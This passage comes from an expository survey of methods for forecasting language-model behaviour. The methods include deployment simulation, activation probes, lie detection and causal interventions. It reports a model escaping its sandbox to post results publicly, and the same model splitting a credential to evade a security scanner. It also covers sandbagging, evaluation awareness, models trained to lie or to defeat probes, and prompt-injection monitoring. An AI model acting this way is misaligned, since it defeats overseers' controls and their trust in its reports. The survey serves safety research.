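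A release can change the mix of requests, because people may ask different things of a more capable model. To measure this effect, the team ran GPT-5.4 on old conversations with GPT-5.2 and on its own conversations. With an otherwise perfect simulation, using the old conversations would have caused errors of at most a factor of about 2.5. Most of the worst errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came instead from differences between the simulated and real systems. This is encouraging because engineers can fix such differences more easily than they can predict what users will do. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are closely related, and the team warns against assuming that the forecasts would stay accurate after a sudden jump in what models can do.

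Agents, which are models that act through tools such as a command line, are harder to simulate. Their behaviour depends on files and websites that may have changed since the original conversation, and running an untested agent on live systems would be dangerous. The team therefore used another language model to simulate the tools' responses, and tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. At first, a judge shown a real and a simulated session mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. Once the simulating model was given the original session, the code as it stood at the time and examples of past tool responses, the figure rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing.

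### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't use ChatGPT's private logs, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024 in return for free access to older models. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with 100,000 of these conversations. The average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. With the public conversations, they correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a given category 63.9% of the time.

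Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. The true rates ranged over four orders of magnitude, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the truth. That is accurate enough to tell common failures from rare ones, but not to set a precise limit on the rate of either. The old conversations also triggered calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use, although people wrote them years before that behavior first appeared. Logs can therefore be used to detect a failure they don't contain, as long as they contain the kind of request that triggers it.

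The method did much worse where such requests were missing. In the six categories most related to agents and tools, such as claiming to have finished work that was not done, errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. WildChat consists largely of short chats, and two-thirds of the sample had at most two user messages.

Sheahan and Carroll also ran 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Eleven of the models had published scores from Petri, a tool from the AI company Anthropic that tests models in made-up high-stakes scenarios. The WildChat and Petri rankings of these eleven models agreed almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.97). Replies in everyday chats may reflect a general tendency that also shows in extreme situations. Or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect ordinary faults, in which case the agreement reveals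 little about extreme situations. Sheahan and Carroll do not settle which explanation is right.

### Predicting decisions from one number

Deployment Simulation has to run the model on every conversation it counts. Using a few of a model's answers to predict others takes much less computation. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked whether a single number, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, can predict many different decisions about the same case.

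The study used 500 cases from each of three areas. The unknown was whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, or which of two versions of a social science experiment would produce the higher result. The model received 16 separate questions about each case, three about how likely something was and thirteen about what decision to make, such as whether to test the patient.

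Some of the decisions were the same problem in different words. Suppose a bet wins two points if an event happens and loses one if it doesn't. Someone who wants the most points on average should accept whenever the probability is above one third. The same threshold applies if missing a case costs twice as much as a false alarm, or if the instructions simply say to act above 33.3%. If z is the inferred belief and τ the threshold, the forecast is

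logit P(act) = α + β (logit z − logit τ)

where logit p = log(p / (1 − p)). The chance of acting rises as the belief passes the threshold, and β sets how sharply.

For the most capable models, beliefs inferred from the likelihood questions predicted the decisions well, and vice versa. The forecasts ordered about 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. For yes-or-no outcomes, this measure is the AUC, the chance that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

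Smolin and Wilder then fitted α and β on two of the three wordings and predicted decisions in the third, and did the same with the three areas. They also changed the wording and the area together. In all these tests, with z inferred from the model's other decisions on the case, the AUC stayed close to 1 for the most capable models, but forecasts for weaker models got much worse. Weaker models also tended to act only at a higher probability when the decision was presented as a bet, an effect that was largely absent in the strongest models.

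A forecaster may not need all 16 questions, since asking the best models only for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of the full set. But a model's belief depends partly on the particular run. When the researchers had a model reason about a case several times and then asked for a probability, about half the variation in its answers depended on which line of reasoning it had followed. Answers from a particular run are therefore better for predicting that run.

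These forecasts rest on association. The model answered the questions separately, so its stated probability could not have caused its decision. The two agree because the same weights processed the same case. This confounder makes the prediction work, and the forecaster doesn't need to know how the network implements it. The forecasts were tested only on cases with a yes-or-no unknown and a decision made in one step, whereas an agent's later choices depend on the results of its earlier ones.

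### Forecasts from scaling trends

Sometimes people want to forecast how well a model will perform before it exists. A scaling law relates a model's performance to the resources used to train it, such as computing power. Performance is usually measured by the loss, which is how badly the model predicts text on average. The loss often falls along a smooth curve as those resources grow.

Scores on particular tasks are less orderly, since some improve steadily with scale while others level off or get worse. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) therefore does not assume that every task follows the same type of curve. It trains a small network on the histories of publicly available models to predict later accuracy from a partial record of accuracy and the losses on individual tokens. Over 66 tasks, the network's forecasts of accuracy had an average error of 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard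 S-shaped curve. The network also worked on families of models and tasks it had not been trained on.

Comparing models from different developers adds a problem of confounding. Newer models tend to have more computing power behind them, but their developers have often also given them more practice on the kinds of question found in tests. A trend across such models mixes the two effects, so it could forecast next year's scores well and still mislead a company that wants to know what extra computing power alone would buy. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) responds to the wide spread among models with similar computing budgets by estimating the highest scores that models with a given budget can reach, rather than the average. (Whether a scaling law explains anything, as opposed to predicting it, is a separate question.)

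### Does a model predict itself best?

A model has privileged access if it has information about itself that outsiders can't get from its behaviour. Forecasts made from outputs alone would miss that information, and asking the model might be an easy way to get it. The standard test compares a model's predictions of its own behaviour with those of a second model that has learned from the same records of that behaviour.

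Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, found that models trained for the task predicted their own behavior more accurately than a second model predicted it. But the second model might have done worse only because it differed from the first. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) therefore compared models with near-identical ones. In tests of 21 models, it found no sign that a model had special knowledge of itself.

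*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* gives some support to privileged access. Across 18 models, reading a model's explanation of its answer removed between 11% and 37% of an observer's errors in predicting the model's answer to a similar question. When the explanation came from another model that had given the same answer, the benefit was 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points smaller. For the GPT-5 family, for instance, the models' own explanations removed 35.9% of the errors, and outsiders' explanations removed 31.7%. Most of the benefit was therefore available from an outsider's explanation. The outsiders all came from other model families, so the comparison doesn't rule out that a more similar model's explanations would help as much as the model's own.

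*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used records of real experiments that tested whether editing a prompt changed a model's behaviour. In one, the model Gemma misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict the effects of such edits, using records about the model itself and, separately, records about the other model. The model trained on the other's records predicted just as well as the one trained on its own.

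A model can also appear to report on its inner states when it is really relying on the text in front of it. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels computed from their own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well or better. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives better evidence of introspection. Lindsey added a pattern for a concept to a model's activations, and the best models noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time. But when Singh and colleagues used only the prompt to push four other models towards a concept, the models often wrongly reported that someone had tampered with their activations. They may have noticed something odd without being able to tell what kind of thing it was.

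The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks but not reliable. The measured advantage for a forecaster is small and may disappear once an outsider has studied enough of the model's record.

### Failures too rare or too new to sample

A sample of a model's outputs can miss rare failures. If a failure occurs with probability p in each conversation, the chance of seeing none in N conversations is (1 − p)ᴺ, or about e^(−Np). For a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, a million simulated conversations have about a 90% chance of missing it, while a service that handled a billion conversations would produce it about 100 times.

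OpenAI says its method works down to rates of about one in 200,000 messages. Spotting an unfamiliar kind of failure takes more evidence, because someone first has to notice a pattern. Williams and colleagues assumed that their search would find any new type of failure that occurred at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. A type has to occur about once in 35,000 conversations to reach ten reliably.

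Testers can find rarer failures by looking for prompts that are likely to cause them, but they then lose track of how often such prompts occur. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, keep track by approaching the failure in stages. They generate random prompts, keep those with the most extreme replies, search for new prompts near these, and repeat. If Fⱼ means reaching stage j, then

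P(failure) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(Fₘ | Fₘ₋₁)

If each stage keeps one prompt in ten, four stages reach events with a probability of one in 10,000, so researchers don't have to generate tens of thousands of ordinary replies. Eshra and colleagues studied replies that run on far too long or repeat themselves, and as few as 200 runs were enough for an estimate. But their prompts are strings of tokens made from random numbers, not user requests, so they say the probabilities are for comparing models under fixed conditions and do not estimate how often a failure will occur in real use.

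A new model can also get into situations that no earlier model reached. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, it did things that the existing tests had not revealed, and OpenAI suspended access to it. In one case it was told to post some results only on the company's Slack, but the public project it was working on had instructions to submit results on GitHub. After about an hour, the model found a weakness in the sandbox, the restricted environment meant to keep it off the internet, and posted the results publicly. Earlier models had given up when they met such a barrier.

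In another case, a security scanner blocked the model from using a login credential. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and put them back together while its program ran, so that the scanner never processed the whole credential.

Tests that end after a few steps, or that score each step separately, give little warning of this. Records of earlier models don't help much either, because those models stopped before the point where the trouble began. OpenAI wrote new tests from the incidents, trained the model further and added a monitor that covers the whole course of the work. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more bad actions, and it judged the missed ones to be minor. OpenAI could use the new tests to predict such failures only because someone had already seen them happen.

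### When a model recognises a test

A tester can write prompts that make rare situations common, for example by giving a model an easy opportunity to cheat. But the model may behave differently if something in the prompt reveals that it is a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use. It labelled between 98.9% and 100% of transcripts from ordinary tests as tests, often because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It labelled only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests.

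A test of whether a model will cheat can be confounded, because the tester puts both the opportunity to cheat and signs of a test into the prompt. Those signs can also change the model's behaviour, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the opportunity.

Suppose a model cheats in 1% of the situations it takes for tests and in 10% of the others. If it recognises 99% of tests, the tester will see it cheat in 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 10%, or about 1.1% of them. In real use, where it takes 5% of situations for tests, it will cheat in 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 10%, or about 9.6%. A forecast based on the tests would therefore be too low by a factor of nearly nine, and running more tests of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

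This is consistent with the rule that seeing a complete prompt and supplying it are equivalent. Each test correctly shows how the model responds to its own prompt. The mistake is to assume the result holds for other prompts that offer the same opportunity without the signs.

In principle, the tester could correct for recognition as the analyst corrected for topic, by averaging the results with and without recognition, each weighted by how common that case is in real use. This requires enough tests that the model did not recognise. In one set of about 10,000 tests for scheming, GPT-5.2 identified 99.99% when asked, which would leave about one unrecognised test. The tester also has to know which tests the model recognised, and asking it afterwards doesn't show whether it recognised a test while answering. Its written reasoning is an incomplete guide, since *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized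 Evaluation Awareness* (2026) is about recognition that never appears there. In the scheming tests, GPT-5.2 mentioned a test of its alignment in its reasoning only 26.8% of the time.

The same paper reports that Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) used steering to change models' awareness of being tested. This changed the models' behaviour on safety-related tasks, but the size and even the direction of the effect differed from model to model, so a tester cannot assume that recognising a test always makes a model behave better.

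Replayed conversations largely avoid the confounding because they contain the same cues as real ones. But they include too few of the dangerous opportunities that testers write prompts to create, and those prompts may contain clues that they are tests.

### Is anything faster than running the model?

The essay *The limited upside of interpretability* argues that other ways of predicting a model's behavior usually can't do better than running the model. Astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years without simulating each day in between, but for some systems, the only way to find out what they will do is to let them run. The essay calls these systems computationally irreducible and gives ecosystems as an example. It argues that advanced AI will probably be similar, so that the most efficient way to predict an agent in a given environment would be to run it there.

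This is plausible for exact outputs. Nobody has a general method for working out a chatbot's next paragraph that is quicker than generating it. Karvonen and colleagues say of their own prediction task that anyone with access to the model could simply run the experiment. But the essay's argument is an analogy with biology, which doesn't prove anything about neural networks.

It also allows that rough predictions can take little work, and a reader's reply to it puts more weight on this point. Nobody can predict the chess program AlphaZero's next move without running it, but anyone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. The evidence on language models supports the reply. A single probability stated by a model predicts a whole set of its decisions, and scaling trends can forecast the test scores of models that nobody has trained yet. Many of the things people most want to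 know, such as how often a model will lie about its work, are rough quantities of this kind.

Running the model is also less straightforward than the argument suggests, because the prediction is only as accurate as the copy of the environment. The 21-fold error for calculator hacking came from running the right model in a system that differed slightly from the real one. Some environments also can't be used for a trial. Testing an agent on live systems to see whether it leaks private data could cause the leak, so a forecaster has to use a simulation or other evidence.

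## Predictions from internal activations that are only read

A model's outputs are poor evidence when it detects that it is being tested or deliberately gives a wrong answer. Anyone with access to the network can also record its activations and use them to predict what it will do. Recording them changes nothing in the network, so the result is an association, the lowest level of Pearl's hierarchy. These readings are now accurate enough, and take little enough compute, for companies to use on live traffic, but what they measure is often unclear.

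### How a probe works

The simplest probe is linear. If h is the list of activations at some layer, the probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Here w holds one weight for each activation, b is a constant, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose a probe for harmful requests reads only two activations, with w = (2, −1) and b = −1. If a prompt produces h = (1.5, 0.5), then w · h + b = 2 × 1.5 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, so p is about 0.82. If a prompt produces h = (0.2, 0.8), the sum is −1.4, so p is about 0.20.

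To train the probe, a researcher runs the network on labelled prompts, saves the activations, and adjusts w and b to minimize the average of −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p), where y is 1 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones. The network's weights stay fixed. The researcher then tests the probe on new prompts, usually by its AUC, which is the fraction of harmful–harmless pairs in which the harmful prompt scores higher. If two harmful prompts score 0.9 and 0.6 and two harmless ones score 0.7 and 0.1, the harmful prompt scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. An AUC near 0 means the probe scores the harmless prompt higher in almost every pair.

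A probe's accuracy is evidence only of what Joshi and colleagues call decodability. Even an AUC of 1 would not show that the activations affect the output, because a probe on H would do equally well in both of the small models described earlier.

Activations also contain no information that is missing from the text. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) points out that the network computes them from the text by a fixed rule, so an observer with unlimited skill could predict just as well from the text alone. Probes are useful because the network has already done much of the interpretation.

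### Probes on live traffic

Companies use probes mainly to catch requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks. Probes are faster and cheaper than running a second language model on every conversation because they reuse activations that the network has already computed.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tried this on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe scored every exchange and passed about 5.5% of them to a classifier that needs more compute. The system then combined the two scores and flagged 0.05% of all traffic. In tests on recorded attacks, the probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes, so together they stopped more attacks than either did alone.

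*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. A plain linear probe missed 14% of short prompts asking for help with cyberattacks, but 99% of long ones, in which large amounts of ordinary code surrounded the request. This probe averaged its score over all the tokens in the prompt. For example, if ten tokens score 4 and ten others score −1, the average is 1.5, and a probe with a threshold of 0 raises an alarm. If the same ten tokens appear among 10,000 that score −1, the average is about −1 and the probe raises no alarm. A better design took weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and used the highest one. It missed 3% of long prompts, although the researchers had trained it only on short ones.

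Agents are harder to monitor because a session may contain hours of harmless work and only a few harmful steps. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a probe for a model called Beam that updates a running summary of the session at every token. With its threshold set to flag at most 5% of a set of difficult but harmless sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in new sessions, while a language model reading the text caught 72.7%. Other language models supplied the labels, so these figures measure agreement with those labels. In a replay of attacks on Beam, the probe lowered the estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%, if an attack counts as blocked whenever the probe flags it before the response ends.

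### Knowledge that a model conceals

Misuse probes mostly classify what is already in the text. A harder task for probes is to detect what a model knows when it gives a false answer. This matters because a model might sandbag, or deliberately do badly, on a test of dangerous abilities.

Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, borrows a method from criminal investigation. An examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible false ones and looks for a stronger bodily response to the true one. For a language model, the details are the options in a multiple-choice question. The method starts with questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything. Let x be the activations at the last token of an option. The method then calculates a direction:

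w = average over these questions of (x for the correct option − average x for the wrong options)

On a new question, it scores each option by x · w and picks the highest.

Dingeto told eight models from five families to give answers that contradicted what they knew. The method still identified the hidden answer with an accuracy of 70% to 87%, depending on the model. On questions whose answers the models did not know, its accuracy was 28% to 40%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

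How much reading internal activations adds to reading outputs depends on how the model hides its knowledge. In one experiment, Dingeto compared Gemma-2-9b's concealed answers with its honest answers to the same questions. A detector based on the model's output probabilities for the possible answers had an AUC of 0.99 when the model gave its wrong answers with little confidence, but only 0.68 when it gave them most confidently. The AUC from internal activations stayed near 0.95 throughout.

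That result comes from one model and one way of inducing concealment. Auditors face a harder task, because they must distinguish a hidden answer from real ignorance. On this task, for a model that hid its abilities unless it received a password, the internal reading had an AUC of 0.89 and the outputs had 0.85. For a model altered by another method, the outputs were slightly better, at 0.86 against 0.85. Combining the two kinds of evidence worked best for both models, with AUCs of 0.93 and 0.90.

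Reading activations in the same way can help check whether a developer has removed dangerous knowledge or only stopped the model from expressing it. After Dingeto trained Gemma-2-9b to forget some of what it knew, the method's accuracy on that material fell from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% it reached on questions the model had never been able to answer.

However, a model can learn to defeat the method. Dingeto trained one to answer correctly when given a trigger, hide its answers otherwise, and keep the difference the method measures between the options near zero. The method's accuracy on hidden answers then fell to 34%, compared with 31% on questions the model didn't know the answers to, although the model still answered 71% correctly with the trigger. A probe fixed in advance did little better, with an accuracy of 37% when fitted and tested on separate questions. An earlier analysis had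 given 68%, but the same questions were used to fit and test the probe.

### Forecasting an answer before it begins

Activations can also help predict an answer before the model starts writing it. In *Context-Answer Metamodels*, He and Jiralerspong (2026) had Qwen3.5-9B answer each of 500,000 prompts four times and averaged the activations at one layer over each answer. They then trained other models to predict these averages from Qwen's activations on the prompt. Some of these models predict the mean over possible answers, and others predict the whole range that random sampling might produce.

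A linear forecaster did best when there were few training prompts but soon stopped improving, while the nonlinear ones kept improving up to the full 500,000. They also worked on two collections of prompts that differed from the training data. One forecaster ranked prompts by how varied their answers would be, with a rank correlation of 0.83 on prompts like those in training and 0.61 and 0.68 on the other two collections. It overstated the variance by between 53% and 96% across the three sets.

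He and Jiralerspong then applied probes for unwanted behaviour to the forecast activations, as if they came from real answers. For all four groups of behaviours tested, including self-harm and deception, using the forecast of the average answer predicted behaviour better than probing the prompt's activations directly, though some gains were small. A developer could use this method to screen prompts for rare behaviour without generating thousands of answers.

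They also used activations from an older model, Qwen2.5, to predict the answer activations of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. This worked almost as well as using those models' own activations. Qwen2.5's activations can't affect what Gemma 4 writes, so this forecast works only because of a confounder, the prompt that both models read. The earlier forecasts based on a model's stated probabilities also worked only because of a confounder.

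### Probes on networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran the standard analysis, which found areas of the salmon's brain that appeared to respond to human emotions. The researchers had tested so many small regions that some seemed to respond only by chance, and they had left out the usual correction for this.

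Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, show that probes can mislead in a similar way. They replaced the weights of BERT, a language model from 2018, with random numbers and trained a probe to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The probe did better than chance, although the network had learned nothing. This is probably because a random network still turns different words into different activations, so the probe can learn which patterns go with words like "wonderful" and "dull".

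Their remedy is to compare the trained network with randomised copies of itself. A researcher trains the same kind of probe on each copy and calculates

p-value = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (1 + number of copies)

Méloux and colleagues used 20 copies, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/21, or about 0.048. A layer could therefore pass the usual 5% threshold only if it outperformed every copy.

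Every layer of the trained BERT predicted the sentiment of reviews much better than guessing, but none passed this test. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers passed, and the measured effects were much smaller than when compared with guessing. In another model, the final layers predicted the locations of named places better than randomised layers did, so the control can confirm a real finding. But with only 20 copies it is strict, because one copy that does well by chance is enough to make a layer fail. The sentiment result therefore does not prove that BERT learned nothing about sentiment.

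Researchers had raised this problem by 2019, when John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks, in which each word gets an arbitrary label. If a probe learns the arbitrary labels as easily as the real ones, its accuracy reflects the probe's ability to memorise more than it reflects the network. Méloux and colleagues also discuss a 2021 study by Abhilasha Ravichander, Yonatan Belinkov and Eduard Hovy, which found that probes can detect properties the network never uses. Such a property may have come in with the words and remained in the activations. Another 2021 study, by Yanai Elazar and colleagues, introduced a way to test whether a network uses a property by removing it from the activations and checking whether the output changes. This test requires an intervention, and even a property the network learned in training may have no effect.

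These problems matter more for explanation than for prediction. A probe on a random network can predict the sentiment of a review, but this doesn't show that the network has learned to recognise sentiment or uses it to choose its output.

### When a truth probe measures something else

Prediction does suffer if a probe has learned something that coincides with its target only in the training data. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, demonstrates this with a game. A model receives a secret bit, 0 or 1, and has to report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A researcher who wants a truth probe might train it on conversations with allies, where the model is expected to be honest. But in those conversations the secret bit always equals the answer that the game requires:

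| Conversation | Secret bit | Required answer |
|---|---|---|
| with an ally | 0 | 0 |
| with an ally | 1 | 1 |
| with a rival | 0 | 1 |
| with a rival | 1 | 0 |

A probe for the truth and a probe for the required answer would receive identical labels, so training produces the same probe. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. With rivals, the two labels are opposites, and so

AUC for the required answer = 1 − AUC for the truth

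Jayabahu tested this on a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned from rewards to always lie to rivals. At the last layer, the probe trained on conversations with allies had an average AUC of 0.006 for the truth when applied to conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUC of 1.000 on the same activations, so the truth could still be read from them. The first result alone could wrongly suggest that the model had learned to keep the truth out of its activations.

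The probe trained on both kinds of conversation had about twice as many examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. The prompt also stated the secret bit, so the probe may have read a copy carried over from the prompt. In another version of the game, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. A probe trained on both kinds then did no better than chance up to layer 16 but was perfect in later layers, which suggests it was reading a result the network had computed. In that version, though, the model lied to rivals only part of the time.

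A probe can have the problem even when it does well on familiar data. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B fourteen different sets of instructions for the game and compared training a new probe for each set with using one fixed probe for all of them. For one set, both probes were perfect on new conversations with allies, but on conversations with rivals the newly trained probe had an AUC of 0.080 and the fixed probe had an AUC of 0.986. This is a failure of identifiability, because both probes fit the data from allies equally well.

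Dingeto found a similar problem in a test with only two possible answers. If a model is lying, the correct answer is the one it did not give, so a probe can find the correct answer by reading the model's output and choosing the other option. One such probe scored 0.985, but it did no better than chance when Dingeto trained it on honest answers and tested it on lies.

Probes for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions to an agent in a web page or file, can also respond to the setting in which attacks occur. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) reports that standard probes flagged a median of 80% of "clean twins", which match the attacks but contain no injection, and 98% of harmless look-alikes. Adding matched harmless examples to the training data reduced these figures to 17% and 11% in applications that had appeared in training, and the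 probes still caught nearly all plain-text attacks.

Some researchers hoped to avoid such coincidences with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that describe activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. Each feature is supposed to have a clear meaning, and a probe that uses meaningful features might be less likely to rely on an accident of the training data. But Méloux and colleagues cite studies from 2025 in which sparse autoencoders often failed to generalise to new settings or tasks. Another study they cite found apparently meaningful features in random networks.

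### When a correlation is good enough for an alarm

An alarm, like the decision about an umbrella, depends only on prediction, so it doesn't matter whether the activations cause the misbehaviour. A company using an alarm also doesn't need the comparison with randomised networks, because it isn't claiming that the network learned anything in particular. But the association has to hold in the conversations the alarm will monitor, at the threshold the company will use.

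A high AUC does not guarantee this. Suppose 10 out of 100 harmless cases score higher than every harmful case, and the other 90 score lower. The AUC is 0.90. But if the company can accept only five false alarms, it has to set the threshold so high that it catches no harmful cases.

Gao found something similar in an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B. A probe read the activations just after the agent received an injected instruction and predicted whether the agent would carry it out. The probe's AUC was 0.92, but at a threshold chosen to keep false alarms below 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instruction. Two other monitors used a threshold meant to allow 10% false alarms but had false-alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0%, because the cases used to set the threshold differed from those in the test. The study covered one small model and slightly fewer harmful cases than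 planned, so it doesn't show how often such failures occur. In two other settings, adding activations to a text-based monitor helped considerably. For high-stakes requests, it raised the share caught at the 5% false-alarm threshold from 38% to 64%.

Several checks follow from these results:

- **Enough harmless cases.** Suppose a company sets the threshold at the highest score among m independent harmless cases. If it wants to be 95% sure that at most 5% of future harmless cases will exceed this score, it needs 0.95ᵐ ≤ 0.05, so m must be at least 59. Gao had only 23 such cases for a web-browsing agent and could not set a threshold at all.
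- **The right unit.** If a probe has a 5% chance of a false alarm at each of ten independent steps, it will interrupt 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of harmless tasks. The company should therefore count false alarms per task.
- **Realistic base rates.** If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a probe that catches 93% of harmful requests and flags 5% of harmless ones will raise about 54 false alarms for each correct one. This is why companies pass flagged conversations to a second classifier instead of blocking them immediately.
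- **Cases that separate the target from its usual companions.** The test data should include harmless twins of attacks for an injection probe, and labelled lies for a truth probe. Labelled lies may not exist for a model that nobody has yet caught lying.
- **A comparison with text.** A monitor that reads the same conversation up to the same point shows whether the activations add anything in practice.
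- **Deliberate evasion.** Kramár and colleagues' chosen probe missed 9% of ordinary short attacks but 42% of those that a language model had rewritten as part of a story.

Even an alarm that passes these checks can stop working if a developer uses its score to train the model. Training that lowers the score might remove the misbehaviour, or it might remove only the signal, as it did in the model that Dingeto trained to evade detection. The developer cannot use the alarm's past accuracy to predict which will happen, because that accuracy is only a correlation and training on the score is an intervention.

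## Experiments that change internal activations

To find out what an activation causes, and not just what it correlates with, a researcher has to change it, run the rest of the network, and compare the result with the unaltered network's output.

In one sense, researchers already have all the causal facts about a network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that listing a network's weights and the arithmetic done with them accounts for its every output but gives people little understanding. Researchers experiment on activations to find a shorter causal account, in terms of parts and concepts that a person can follow.

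### How the experiments work

An ablation often replaces a component's activations with a neutral value, and the choice of value matters. Suppose an activation is 5 for English text and 6 for Chinese. Setting it to 0 removes the information about the language, but it also removes the 5 that later layers normally receive. Setting it to its average, 5.5, removes only the information. For a direction d of length one, with μ as the average activations, the version that keeps the average is

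h′ = h − ((h − μ) · d) d

Activation patching needs three runs. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate a common form of it, causal tracing, with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of":

1. Run the model normally. It gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle" and run the model again. The probability falls to 0.001.
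3. Repeat the noisy run, but at one layer and one token, copy in the activations from the normal run.

The result is the fraction of the lost probability that the copy restores:

(p_patched − p_noisy) / (p_normal − p_noisy)

If the copy raised the probability to 0.5, the fraction would be 0.499/0.922, or about 0.54. Researchers repeat this for every token and layer to map where information about the answer passes through the network. They usually copy several neighbouring layers at once. They can also copy in the other direction, from the noisy run into the normal one, and check whether the answer becomes less likely.

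Researchers who steer a model usually add a chosen vector to the model's activations at every token it generates. Adding a large enough vector in any direction will change the output, so careful experimenters also try random vectors of the same size for comparison.

### Swapping activations to test an algorithm

These experiments can show that a component matters without showing what it computes. An interchange intervention tests a specific proposal about what it computes. The Stanford AI Lab explains the method with a network that adds three numbers. Someone proposes that the network adds the first two numbers, stores their sum S at a certain place H, and then adds the third. The test goes as follows:

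1. Work through the proposed algorithm on a base input, [1, 3, 5]. S is 4 and the output is 9.
2. Work through it on a source input, [4, 5, 6]. Here S is 9.
3. Return to the base input, but set S to 9. The algorithm now gives 9 + 5 = 14.
4. Do the same to the network. Run it on [4, 5, 6], copy the activations at H into the run on [1, 3, 5], and see whether it outputs 14.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps in which the network does what the algorithm predicts. With base inputs bᵢ and source inputs sᵢ,

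IIA = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[ F(bᵢ; H ← H(sᵢ)) = A(bᵢ; S ← S(sᵢ)) ]

Here F is the network's most probable answer, A is the algorithm's answer, the arrow means "replace with", and 1[…] is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't.

Imagine two networks that always add correctly. One stores the sum of the first two numbers at H, as proposed. The other stores the sum of the last two. No test of their ordinary outputs could tell them apart, but four swaps into the base input [1, 3, 5] do:

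| Source input | Algorithm predicts | First two numbers stored at H | Last two numbers stored at H |
|---|---|---|---|
| [4, 5, 6] | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| [2, 2, 5] | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| [3, 1, 9] | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| [2, 6, 6] | 13 | 13 | 13 |

The first network has an IIA of 4/4 = 1 and the second has 1/4 = 0.25. The second network's one match is a coincidence, because the first and third numbers of that source are both larger than the base's by 1. If the first and third numbers differed by the same amount in every test input, the wrong proposal would get a perfect score. Interchange interventions can therefore fail in the same way as the truth probe trained only on conversations with allies. The experimenter has to include inputs for which rival proposals predict different results.

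In real networks, a concept is often spread over many activations that also carry other information. Researchers therefore look for a reversible map φ that transforms the activations so that the concept occupies a few of the new coordinates. They swap those coordinates and transform the result back. Usually φ is a rotation, and a program adjusts it until as many swaps as possible match the algorithm. They then measure IIA on new inputs.

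### A variable that can be both read and changed

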